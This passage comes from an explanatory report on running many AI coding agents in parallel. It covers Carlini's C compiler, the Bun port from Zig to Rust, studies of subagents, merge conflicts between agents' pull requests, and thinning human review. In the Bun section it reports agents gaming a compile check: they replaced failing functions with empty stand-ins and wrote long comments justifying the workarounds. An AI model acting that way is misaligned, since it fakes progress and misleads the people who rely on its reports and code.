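Embedding-shapes was annoyed enough to try building a browser with one agent. This took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million in Cursor's project, according to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026). The browser displayed Willison's blog with everything in place except one image. It was only a basic renderer, whereas Cursor's agents were also writing a JavaScript engine. Lin intended Cursor's browser as a test of how to coordinate agents and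 not for outside use. Still, one person and one agent produced much of the same visible result, so Cursor's project is poor evidence that this kind of job needs hundreds of agents.

### Carlini's compiler

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents wrote one for the C language, with the goal of compiling the kernel of the Linux operating system. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over two weeks they went through nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000. They used 2 billion input tokens, less than a sixth of what one of Lin's machines had sent in two days.

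Carlini used no planner. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended, with the same instructions to find the next problem and work on it. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder in the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

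Carlini's locks probably worked better than Lin's because each one covered a single task, while Lin's covered a file that every agent needed. If an agent forgot to delete its lock, it would block the others from only that task. Carlini also had many failing tests, each of which gave an agent a specific task, so agents didn't have to judge what was important or choose to take on vague work. But he used a newer model and fewer agents than Lin eventually did, and neither of them tested which difference mattered.

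#### One bug for sixteen agents

The scheme stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. After passing 99% of the test suite, each agent had worked on compiling a different open-source program, but the kernel was a single enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini broke up the job with GCC, a long-established compiler that he could trust to be right:

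1. A test program chooses some of the kernel's files at random for the new compiler and has GCC compile all the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault lies outside the chosen files.
3. If it fails, the program hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again, until it has narrowed down where the fault is.

Each agent could now look for a different bug in a different set of files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler processed two particular files together, so the agents later had to search for those pairs too.

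Carlini spent most of his effort on this kind of testing. He wrote that the checks had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He had the tests print only a few lines, since long output fills an agent's memory. Agents have no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation and criticising the design.

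The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can compile a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor, large programs such as the database SQLite, and the game Doom. On ordinary PC processors, it needs GCC to compile the code for one early step of starting Linux, because the code it generates for that step is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limits but had little success, because new features and fixes frequently broke something else.

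Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design becomes more important when AI does the implementation. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to find their weaknesses, was less comfortable and worried about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves.

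### Sumner's port of Bun

Lattner also thought that rewriting and translating existing programs was becoming work for AI, and Sumner soon tried this on Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and that the team kept fixing crashes and leaks caused by memory-management mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. He estimated that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken a small team about a year, with all other development stopped. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

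Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through every data structure in the program and recorded how long its memory had to last. Sumner read both documents himself and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, the agents had disrupted one another's work. One ran a git command that set aside all unsaved changes in the folder, another restored them, and a third wiped the folder back to its last saved state. A separate worktree for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner used four worktrees with 16 agents in each and banned every git command except one that saved a specific file. Steinberger's agents also shared a folder, but he had only three to eight of them. With 64, Sumner needed both the ban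 and a division of the work by file.

#### Two reviewers who know nothing

Agents worked in groups of four. One translated a file or fixed a problem, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner thinks an agent that has written something is biased towards getting it accepted, as a person would be. In one case the new code handed a piece of memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust released the same memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after it was released and then tried to release it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer caught the error.

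The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took two days and that nothing worked at the end of it. Sumner then had the compiler list all the errors, about 16,000, and the agents worked through them. (The Pragmatic Engineer's figure of 1,600 appears to be a mistake.) After that, they worked through Bun's failing tests. In the first full run on the team's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. The tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor on 14 May, and the team merged the port that day.

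For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents and read their output. Much like Lopopolo's team, he responded to recurring faults by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, after he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and this stopped within a few hours.

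*Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes a comment he made on 5 May, after outsiders had noticed the work, that there was a very high chance all the code would be thrown away. He changed his mind as more tests passed and he saw how closely the new code matched the old. Like Cherny, he didn't have to pay what a customer would.

#### What the tests didn't cover

The port added about a million lines. It passed 99.8% of the existing tests, according to the programmer's blog wiggels-dev, which credits Dylan Conway as well as Sumner. The day after the merge, someone reported that the port failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that looks for forbidden memory operations in Rust programs. The same person claimed that parts of the code labelled safe could still cause such operations.

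Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" where the compiler can't verify their memory use. devtake, citing another site's count, reports more than 13,000 such blocks in Bun's 681,000 lines, compared with 73 in about 350,000 lines of uv, a tool for Python programmers. It calls this 181 times the density, but its own figures work out to about 90 times. Bun has to use many unsafe blocks because it is built around a JavaScript engine written in C++. Even so, the compiler can't yet fully provide the protection that was the reason for moving to Rust. Sumner planned from the start to translate literally first and remove unsafe code gradually.

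Liu (2026) objects more generally that nobody on the team has read all of the new code. He argues that however many tests the code passes, it is a black box to its maintainers, who will find this out when they have to debug a serious failure. Sumner at least kept the old structure, so someone who knew a Zig file could find the matching Rust one. Anyone debugging Lin's browser would have no original to consult.

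The port has worked well so far where people have reported using it. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the port since 17 June and starts 10% faster on Linux, and that barely anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained an unreleased version of Bun. As of 19 July, other users could get the port only as an early test version. The software company Prisma put it into production and found that it behaved better than the stable release under Prisma's conditions. Prisma still thinks that the unsafe code needs an audit and that people need to review the translated code in pieces small enough to follow.

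### What told the agents they were right

| | Lin's browser | Carlini's compiler | Sumner's port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents at once | About 2,000 | 16 | 64 |
| Length of main run | A week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| How the work was divided | Planners wrote tasks | Agents claimed failing tests, then parts of the kernel | By file, then by compiler error, then by failing test |
| What the agents checked against | Web standards, reference images | Test suites, existing programs, GCC | The Zig original, Bun's own tests |
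| Result | Displays pages, with visible faults | Builds Linux, but can't replace GCC | In use inside Claude Code |

In each project, people had already decided what the program should do and written it down in a form agents could use. Sumner's agents had the most guidance. Bun's tests, which contain about a million separate checks, are written in TypeScript and test only how the program behaves, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Willison (2026) treats them as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass, whatever its language. Lin's agents had the least guidance. They could read the standards, compare screenshots with reference images and see whether the code compiled, but the standards needed interpreting, and Lin had deliberately let the agents save work that didn't compile.

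Of the three projects, those with stronger references ended with more usable programs. This is only suggestive, because there were so few projects and their models and aims differed. But it fits what Carlini found on a smaller scale, when his agents made no progress on the kernel until each of them could use GCC to find which files were at fault.

A reference like this replaces some of a reviewer's reading, but people had to make it first. Sumner wrote Bun's first line of code in April 2021, and his agents drew on five years of decisions and bug fixes. A new feature has no old version to compare it with, which is one reason Lopopolo still steers an agent by hand when he turns a new design into a prototype.

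Agents can also pass checks against a reference and still produce unsatisfactory work. Comparison with GCC showed Carlini's agents whether the kernel worked, but not whether their compiler was fast or easy to extend. Bun's tests didn't check whether all the Rust code followed Rust's memory rules. Lin's first browser ended up with a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, and the agents could not have learned this from their instructions or screenshots.

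### Would fewer agents have done as well?

None of the three engineers repeated his project with a single agent. Two experiments from autumn 2026 compared using one agent with using several on smaller programs, with agents that could start their own subagents.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* compares Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) on the same 354 tasks, with subagents allowed and switched off. With subagents allowed, the share of tasks fully solved ranged from 2.3 percentage points higher to 11.9 lower, depending on the agent, and each agent used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. The runs cost more than $20,000 in total, slightly more than Carlini's compiler.

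| Tasks solved, with subagents / without | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one fault in an existing project (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.0% / 71.0% | 59.0% / 83.0% | 59.0% / 77.0% |
| Rebuilding code in another language (RepoZero) | 40.7% / 40.0% | 26.7% / 42.7% | 38.7% / 37.3% |
| Building a library from a description (NL2Repo) | 57.7% / 34.6% | 65.4% / 57.7% | 46.2% / 57.7% |

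Subagents did the most harm when the task was to fix a single fault, which leaves little work to divide. They helped Codex and Claude Code most when the task was to build a whole library. The middle row is closest to Sumner's port, and there subagents made almost no difference to two agents, while the third did considerably worse with them. Runs with subagents took longer on average in all nine comparisons.

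Part of the loss may come from the time limit. In one task, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back before time ran out. The main agent never combined or tested the pieces, and the program passed 92 of its 440 tests. Claude Code's runs with subagents averaged about 39 minutes in both the second and third rows of the table, so many may also have run out of time. Sumner's agents had no deadline, and he had planned how to divide the work before they began.

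Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared a single Codex agent with one that could start up to 20 subagents. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two sets and allowed the agents up to four hours. Every task required building a whole program, and hidden tests scored the result. In one set, ProgramBench, the agents could also run the original program and compare its output with their own, much as Carlini's agents did with GCC.

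Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. On ProgramBench the gain came mostly from the hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues found that most of the benefit on such tasks came from more checking, which doesn't require more agents. On a task to rebuild a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passed, while with subagents it reached 77%. With one extra instruction, to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code, a single agent reached 75% at a fraction of the cost. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did more checking unprompted. On atlas it passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two points.

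Lyu and colleagues also kept agents working for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. These runs are closer to the three large projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol and subagents, they cost about $500 each, compared with less than $20 for a run that stopped by itself. Agents with subagents usually overtook single agents late in the run, even at equal cost, unless their code broke. A single agent working in one long conversation tended to keep making small edits to the same code, with little improvement. Restarting it in fresh sessions gave faster early progress on all three tasks. The agent with subagents also split its code into more files. It had a clear lead on delta, a program for displaying differences between files, where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. The lead was small or absent where the single agent had divided the code itself.

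Carlini's loop already combined fresh sessions with constant checking against a reference, so part of his result may be due more to the loop than to having 16 agents in it. The case for parallel agents is stronger in Sumner's project because of its size. His 64 agents took about two days to produce the first translation. At the same pace, one agent would have needed 128 days, or somewhat less, since an overloaded disk sometimes held up the 64 agents for minutes at a time. Even if a single agent had done the job just as well, Bun's developers would have waited about four months for a first draft that didn't yet compile, while the old code kept changing.

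## Merge conflicts between agents' pull requests

Sumner started all 64 of his agents himself, so he could decide which files they touched. In an ordinary shared project, agents working at the same time may belong to different people, or to one person who didn't consider which files each request would involve. Two research teams have used GitHub data to measure how often the resulting pull requests conflict.

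### Three levels of conflict

Take a shop that keeps its prices in a database. One function, `get_price`, looks up a price and another, `update_price`, changes it. Two agents start from the same code, and their changes can clash in three ways:

1. One agent makes `update_price` reject negative prices, and the other makes it record who changed the price. Both rewrite the same lines, so git stops and leaves somebody to combine them. This is a textual conflict.
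2. One agent adds a required currency to `get_price` and corrects every existing call. The other builds a new page that calls `get_price` the old way. They edited different lines, so git merges them without complaint, but the program no longer compiles. This is a build conflict.
3. One agent makes `get_price` keep each price in memory after looking it up, and makes `update_price` clear the stored copy. The other adds a function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. A customer looks up a price of 100, a bulk update lowers it to 80, and the next customer still sees 100. This is a semantic conflict.

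The stale price example comes from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026). Neither Git nor a compiler can detect the error. Tests might miss it too, because each agent tests its own feature and has no reason to look up a price, change it in bulk and look it up again.

### Replaying the merges

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* covers 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories. Of those pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's, and they came from only 40.2% of the repositories. Ten busy repositories account for 91.4% of the overlapping pairs, so the researchers took one pair from each of 747 repositories. They had git try to merge the two branches, without compiling or running anything.

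Pairs of pull requests from different agent products, such as Codex and Cursor, conflicted in 48 of 115 cases (41.7%), compared with 119 of 601 (19.8%) for pairs from the same product. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files, while dependency lists, which people often blame, made up only 3.9%. In about 42% of conflicts, either one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents.

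Those last percentages count files, and each conflicting pair had about ten conflicted files on average. A few pairs in which one agent removed or moved a whole folder could account for many of those files. Counted by pair, 66.5% of the conflicts involved source code.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tested 107,026 agent pull requests for conflicts with their base branches, the shared code they were meant to join. They found conflicts in 27.67%, with rates from about 15% for GitHub's Copilot to about 32% for Codex.

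### Old branches and abandoned work

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, October 2026) reports that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had not changed any of the same files. This weakens the three researchers' earlier analysis of the paired merges.

Two agents' branches can conflict even when the agents edited different pages, if the branches started at different times. Suppose one agent starts in March and edits the login page. Somebody else then rewrites that page, and in June a second agent starts from the newer code and edits only the settings page. The second agent's branch includes the rewrite, so merging the two branches causes a conflict between the rewrite and the first agent's edit.

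Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild the 79 conflicting pairs so that both changes started from the same code. They succeeded for 48, and all 48 merged cleanly. Many of these conflicts may therefore have happened because a branch was out of date, which can also happen to a developer using a single agent. If the same proportion held among same-agent pairs, their conflict rate would fall from 19.8% to about 10%.

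The gap between same-agent and cross-agent pairs also shrank. In 60 repositories with both kinds of pairs, 17 same-agent pairs and 26 cross-agent pairs conflicted, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Subramanian and colleagues no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) likewise found almost the same rate of conflict with the base branch in repositories that used several agent products (30.8%) as in those that used one (31.2%).

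Some pairs may be alternative attempts at one task. A developer who asks two agents for the same feature and keeps the better version loses nothing if the two conflict. Such attempts would also tend to create the same new file twice. Only about 1.2% of overlapping pairs have nearly identical titles, but many duplicates probably have different titles. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), summarising earlier research, lists duplication among the main reasons for rejecting agent pull requests. The merge results don't separate alternative attempts from changes that people intended to keep together.

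It is also unclear how many pairs came from a single developer. Researchers could check this for most of the data because, according to Russo, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under the account of the developer who launched them. The July analysis sorted pairs only by product, so it grouped one developer's two Codex sessions with those of two strangers who both use Codex. The full dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), averages about 13 pull requests per developer, so one person must often be behind several. That average is weak evidence about the popular repositories in the merge test, where two pull requests are more likely to come from strangers.

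The 33,596 pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. Codex wrote about two thirds of them, though OpenAI launched its cloud version only in mid-May, and Claude Code wrote 459. The data predate GPT-5 and the autumn when Willison and others took up parallel agents, so they are weak evidence about people who now run three to five sessions at once. Newer agents may be better at updating their branches before they submit, but they also take on larger tasks.

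The 27.67% figure comes only from pull requests that nobody had merged, about 15% of the dataset. Ogenrwot and Businge couldn't test merged ones because git doesn't keep a record of conflicts that people resolved before merging. They tested open pull requests against the base branch as it stood when they collected the data, so an abandoned one could conflict with months of other people's changes. If none of the merged pull requests had ever conflicted, the 29,609 conflicts they found would be about 3% of the whole dataset. The true share is higher, but nobody can tell by how much. They also cite an earlier finding that conflicts caused only a little over 1% of rejections of agent pull requests.

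### How often people's changes conflict

Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, replayed the merges in nine open-source projects up to February 2010. Git could not combine the changes in 16% of the merges, and the rate ranged from 6% to 42% across projects. Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality*, found conflicts in 19.32% of 36,122 merges in 143 Java projects. They excluded projects with no conflicts, which raises the figure.

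These studies count merges that developers chose to make, whereas the agent study paired branches that people may not have wanted to combine. The closest human equivalent is another test by Brun and colleagues, who took branches that developers eventually merged and tried merging earlier versions of them. On average, 19% of those attempts conflicted. The same-agent rate was 19.8%, so there is no good evidence that agents' changes conflict more often than people's.

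Git misses many conflicts, including those between changes written by people. In three of Brun's projects with tests the researchers could run, 1% of merges were clean but failed to build, and another 6% failed tests. These made up a third of all the conflicts. There is no comparable figure for agents, but experiments show that their changes can also fail after a clean merge. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of pull requests that had been merged into Django, a web framework, and had agents redo the two tasks in each pair separately. Combining the results broke something in only one of 834 runs. But the original pull requests had already passed review, and the researchers had kept only pairs whose human versions merged cleanly. When they built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other had to use, 105 of 108 runs failed after a clean merge.

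### Avoiding conflicts

Splitting work by file, as most of the experienced users at Microsoft Research did, should prevent many textual conflicts. Only 7.38% of the overlapping pairs in Subramanian and colleagues' larger dataset shared any file, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and settings. Splitting work this way takes planning time, and it is hard to know beforehand which files a task will touch. A language model that saw only titles and descriptions could tell a pair that would share a file from one that wouldn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who has read both agents' plans can probably do better. Splitting by file also doesn't prevent the stale price if the two functions are in different files.

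A branch left in a worktree for a week goes out of date, like the March branch above. Somebody has to keep bringing in the latest shared code and rerunning the tests. Making pull requests smaller does little to prevent conflicts unless they become very small. Ogenrwot and Businge found conflicts in 9.9% of pull requests that changed about two lines, nearly 30% at about 25 lines, and 32 to 33% at larger sizes up to a couple of hundred lines.

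Another option is to make overlapping tasks wait for each other. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this on the histories of 97 repositories:

| Rule for starting work | Overlaps removed (median) | Added time (median) |
|---|---|---|
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167% |
| Delay only tasks that will share a file, with perfect foresight | 100% | 33% |
| Delay tasks that a model predicts will share a file | 92% | 65% |

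The simulation assumes that every task takes as long as it did originally. Much of the delay would also be unnecessary, because in a separate test only 21% of pairs that shared source files conflicted. The delay matters less to developers who can't review the results any faster. Willison, who could land one significant change at a time, would have lost little by letting a second overlapping task wait.

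Checking for textual conflicts is much faster than predicting them. A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so testing all 45 pairs among ten open pull requests takes about a second. Brun and colleagues built a tool called Crystal that ran trial merges in the background for human developers, and also built the combined code and ran its tests. Building and testing take longer than merging, but they can catch errors such as a missing currency or a stale price.

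Xia and colleagues tried telling an agent what another agent had changed. A short message fixed 89 of the 108 runs with deliberately clashing tasks. However, they generated the message from a change that was already complete. Two agents working at the same time would have only plans or half-finished code to describe, and the researchers did not test that.

### Combining the changes

A merge queue lands approved pull requests in order and tests each one together with those ahead of it. Gas Town's Refinery does something similar in batches. A queue catches build conflicts, and it catches semantic conflicts if a test covers them. It can also delay everyone, as Lin's merging agent did. If the tests take 20 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can land at most 72 changes a day. Batches are faster until one fails and the queue has to find the change responsible.

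Many teams let agents resolve the conflicts, as Carlini and OpenAI's Symphony did. Some conflicts look easy to resolve. In a pilot of 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared the code each project ended up with to the results of three simple rules: keep the later pull request's version, keep the earlier one's, or keep both. At least one rule matched the final code exactly in 76% of the conflicting passages. But choosing the right rule each time takes judgement, and none of the rules worked for the other 24%. The researchers did not test how well an AI model would do.

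*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares ordinary git merges with a model that reconciles two agents' finished changes, using Claude Opus 4.8. On two sets of tasks, the reconciling model raised the pass rate by zero to eight percentage points. Its best pass rates were only 26% on one set and 63% on the other, though some failures may come from mistakes in the agents' individual changes.

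A person should probably read the resolved code carefully. Brindescu and colleagues found that code involved in merge conflicts was twice as likely to contain a bug, although that code may have been difficult to begin with. If an agent resolves a conflict after a reviewer has approved the pull request, the result includes code the reviewer hasn't seen.

### Databases and servers

Worktrees separate files, but agents may still share the database and servers on the developer's machine. Roo Code's *Running Multiple Agents on One Repo Is Harder Than It Looks* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells coding agents, describes two typical accidents. In one, an agent changes the structure of the local database while another is still using the old structure, so the second agent's tests fail although its code is correct. In the other, two agents try to start the same server, and the one that fails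 gets an error that looks like a bug in its code. In both cases, the agent that gets the failure might then change correct code.

A developer quoted in the post had about five code editors open, with three or four agents in each, and personally kept the agents from interfering with one another. This takes no time to set up, but it uses attention he needs for everything else.

The alternative is to give each agent its own database and server in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine. Roo Code says this takes a lot of work to set up and little afterwards, and suggests it for teams that need true isolation. Cloud agents often come with such an environment, though companies that sell them have a reason to recommend it. Lopopolo's team did something similar for its worktrees. A developer with two agents and one local database will probably find it easier to let the task that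 changes the database finish before starting the other.

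## Review and code quality when output outruns the reviewers

Two changes can merge cleanly and pass every test even though one of them does something nobody wanted. Catching such changes has mostly been a reviewer's job. The most detailed record of what happens to reviewers when output doubles is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software firm through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

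### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The firm paid for Cursor and later Claude Code without limiting token use. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

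Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To account for this, the researchers compared each developer's monthly count before and after she first used the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 when she starts using AI, while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, she would probably have reached 22 anyway. The researchers would attribute only the increase from 22 to 26, about 18%, to AI.

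By this method, output barely changed when the email went out, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as she used it more. The researchers' main estimate for April 2026 is a gain of 1.46 times, well below the raw 2.09. Two stricter methods put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

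The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests developers did not hit the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the rise could be due to chance.

He et al. say their estimates are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average. The firm was keen on AI, had many new repositories, and faced a public target. Its spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twelve times as fast as output per developer.

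### What happened to review

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

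The number of pull requests at the firm grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level because the firm had more developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Across the firm, the share of pull requests that drew a comment fell from 39% to 21% while the volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. That implies the number of commented pull requests rose by about two thirds, little more than the growth in reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. These are rough estimates, since the shares and volumes may not start from exactly the same months, but they suggest that each reviewer had a more or less fixed amount of careful attention to give.

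Among merged pull requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

The usual measures showed no clear damage. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so developers now discard 15 pull requests in a hundred instead of nine. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier generally.

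This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against a slow decline. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and a developer with an agent may find it easier to add a fix than to reverse the change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 usage, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones from AI-written code. Their data don't include production incidents or customer reports.

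Review has also thinned in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among a group the paper labels "fleet operators".

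The label seems to refer to people who run many agents, so this figure is the most relevant of these to parallel work. But the same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the analysis found no trace of AI in any pull request. These contributors got less review than others before agents arrived, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

Many reviewers now use AI themselves. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers who responded to a survey used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to 23% had it write review comments on its own. Interviews in the same study suggest that the rising number of pull requests leads people to use these tools.

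### From commits to releases

More work remains between merging a pull request and having software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured more of these later stages, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. The study paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many of the adopter's contemporaries might have been using AI undetected. It covers more than 100,000 developers.

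One paper sorts the tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, "sync" agents work while the developer watches, and "async" agents work alone and hand back a pull request. A developer who had adopted all three made about 180% more commits than before, contributed to 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program for others to use.

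The 180% rise in commits includes async agents, but the 30% rise in releases doesn't. Async agents can't publish a release themselves, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. For the other two generations of tools alone, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which every stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort, such as review. Extra code helps more when it can easily replace that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily it can, at 0.25, a low value. For example, suppose 1% more code normally raises a stage's output by 0.5%. If human effort stays fixed, their formula implies that doubling the code raises the stage's output by about 21%, and that no amount of code raises it by more than about 26%. A gain has to pass through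 several such stages before it reaches a release.

The model fits the pattern, but it can't establish that review holds releases back, because it assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it. Developers may also release less because they have run out of things worth releasing. The same paper finds that more new apps have appeared in the main app stores since mid-2025, with no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The developers in the study adopted their tools by December 2025 and the data cover only public repositories, so a company using the models of autumn 2026 might see a different ratio. He and colleagues had no release records, and some of their firm's 2.09 could shrink in the same way.

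Both studies measure AI coding in general and don't record how many agents a developer ran at once, so they count a person running one agent the same as a person running eight. Judging by OpenAI's usage records, most of the people behind the gains probably rarely ran two agents at once.

In a randomised experiment that METR began in August 2025, 57 open-source developers timed tasks they already planned to do, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier study, which found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. This time, AI cut those ten developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the range again included no effect.

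These timings were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, and the error could be large. A developer might start an agent at 2:00, work on something unrelated, come back at 2:40 and spend ten minutes checking the result. She could report ten minutes or fifty. If the job would have taken an hour by hand, AI made her either 6 times or 1.2 times as fast, depending on which she reported. Reporting ten minutes would also leave out any time she lost recalling the task.

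METR judged this less serious than the loss of participants and tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low. The two problems compound for parallel work, because the developers who rely most on several agents are likely to be among those who stay away, and when they do take part, their times are the least reliable.

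### Quality drift

Quality drift happens when many contributions that each looked acceptable make a program harder to change. It develops more slowly than the single faults that reversed changes and failed tests point to. Agents can duplicate code, as when two in separate worktrees each write a function to format a date because neither can see the other's. Drift can also mean that code gains more branches and special cases than the job needs, or that a team no longer knows why its program works as it does.

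*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) tracks open-source projects that adopted coding agents in 2025. All three researchers also worked on the company study. Changes in code duplication were small and inconsistent. In projects that adopted agents as their first AI tool, complexity rose by about 21%, and the increase later reached about 49%. In projects that already used AI in their editors, complexity was rising before the agents arrived, so agents can't be responsible for all of the increase there.

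Other findings from that period are more favourable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 with matched human ones. The odds that agent code contained a "security smell", a pattern that often signals a vulnerability, were 0.63 times those for human code, mostly because agents less often wrote passwords into the code or ran text as if it were a program. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 63% more code smells in AI-generated code, but those are signs of poor design in general, so the two results don't conflict. Both results are dated, since the tools they describe predate the models that Willison and others credit with making agents reliable.

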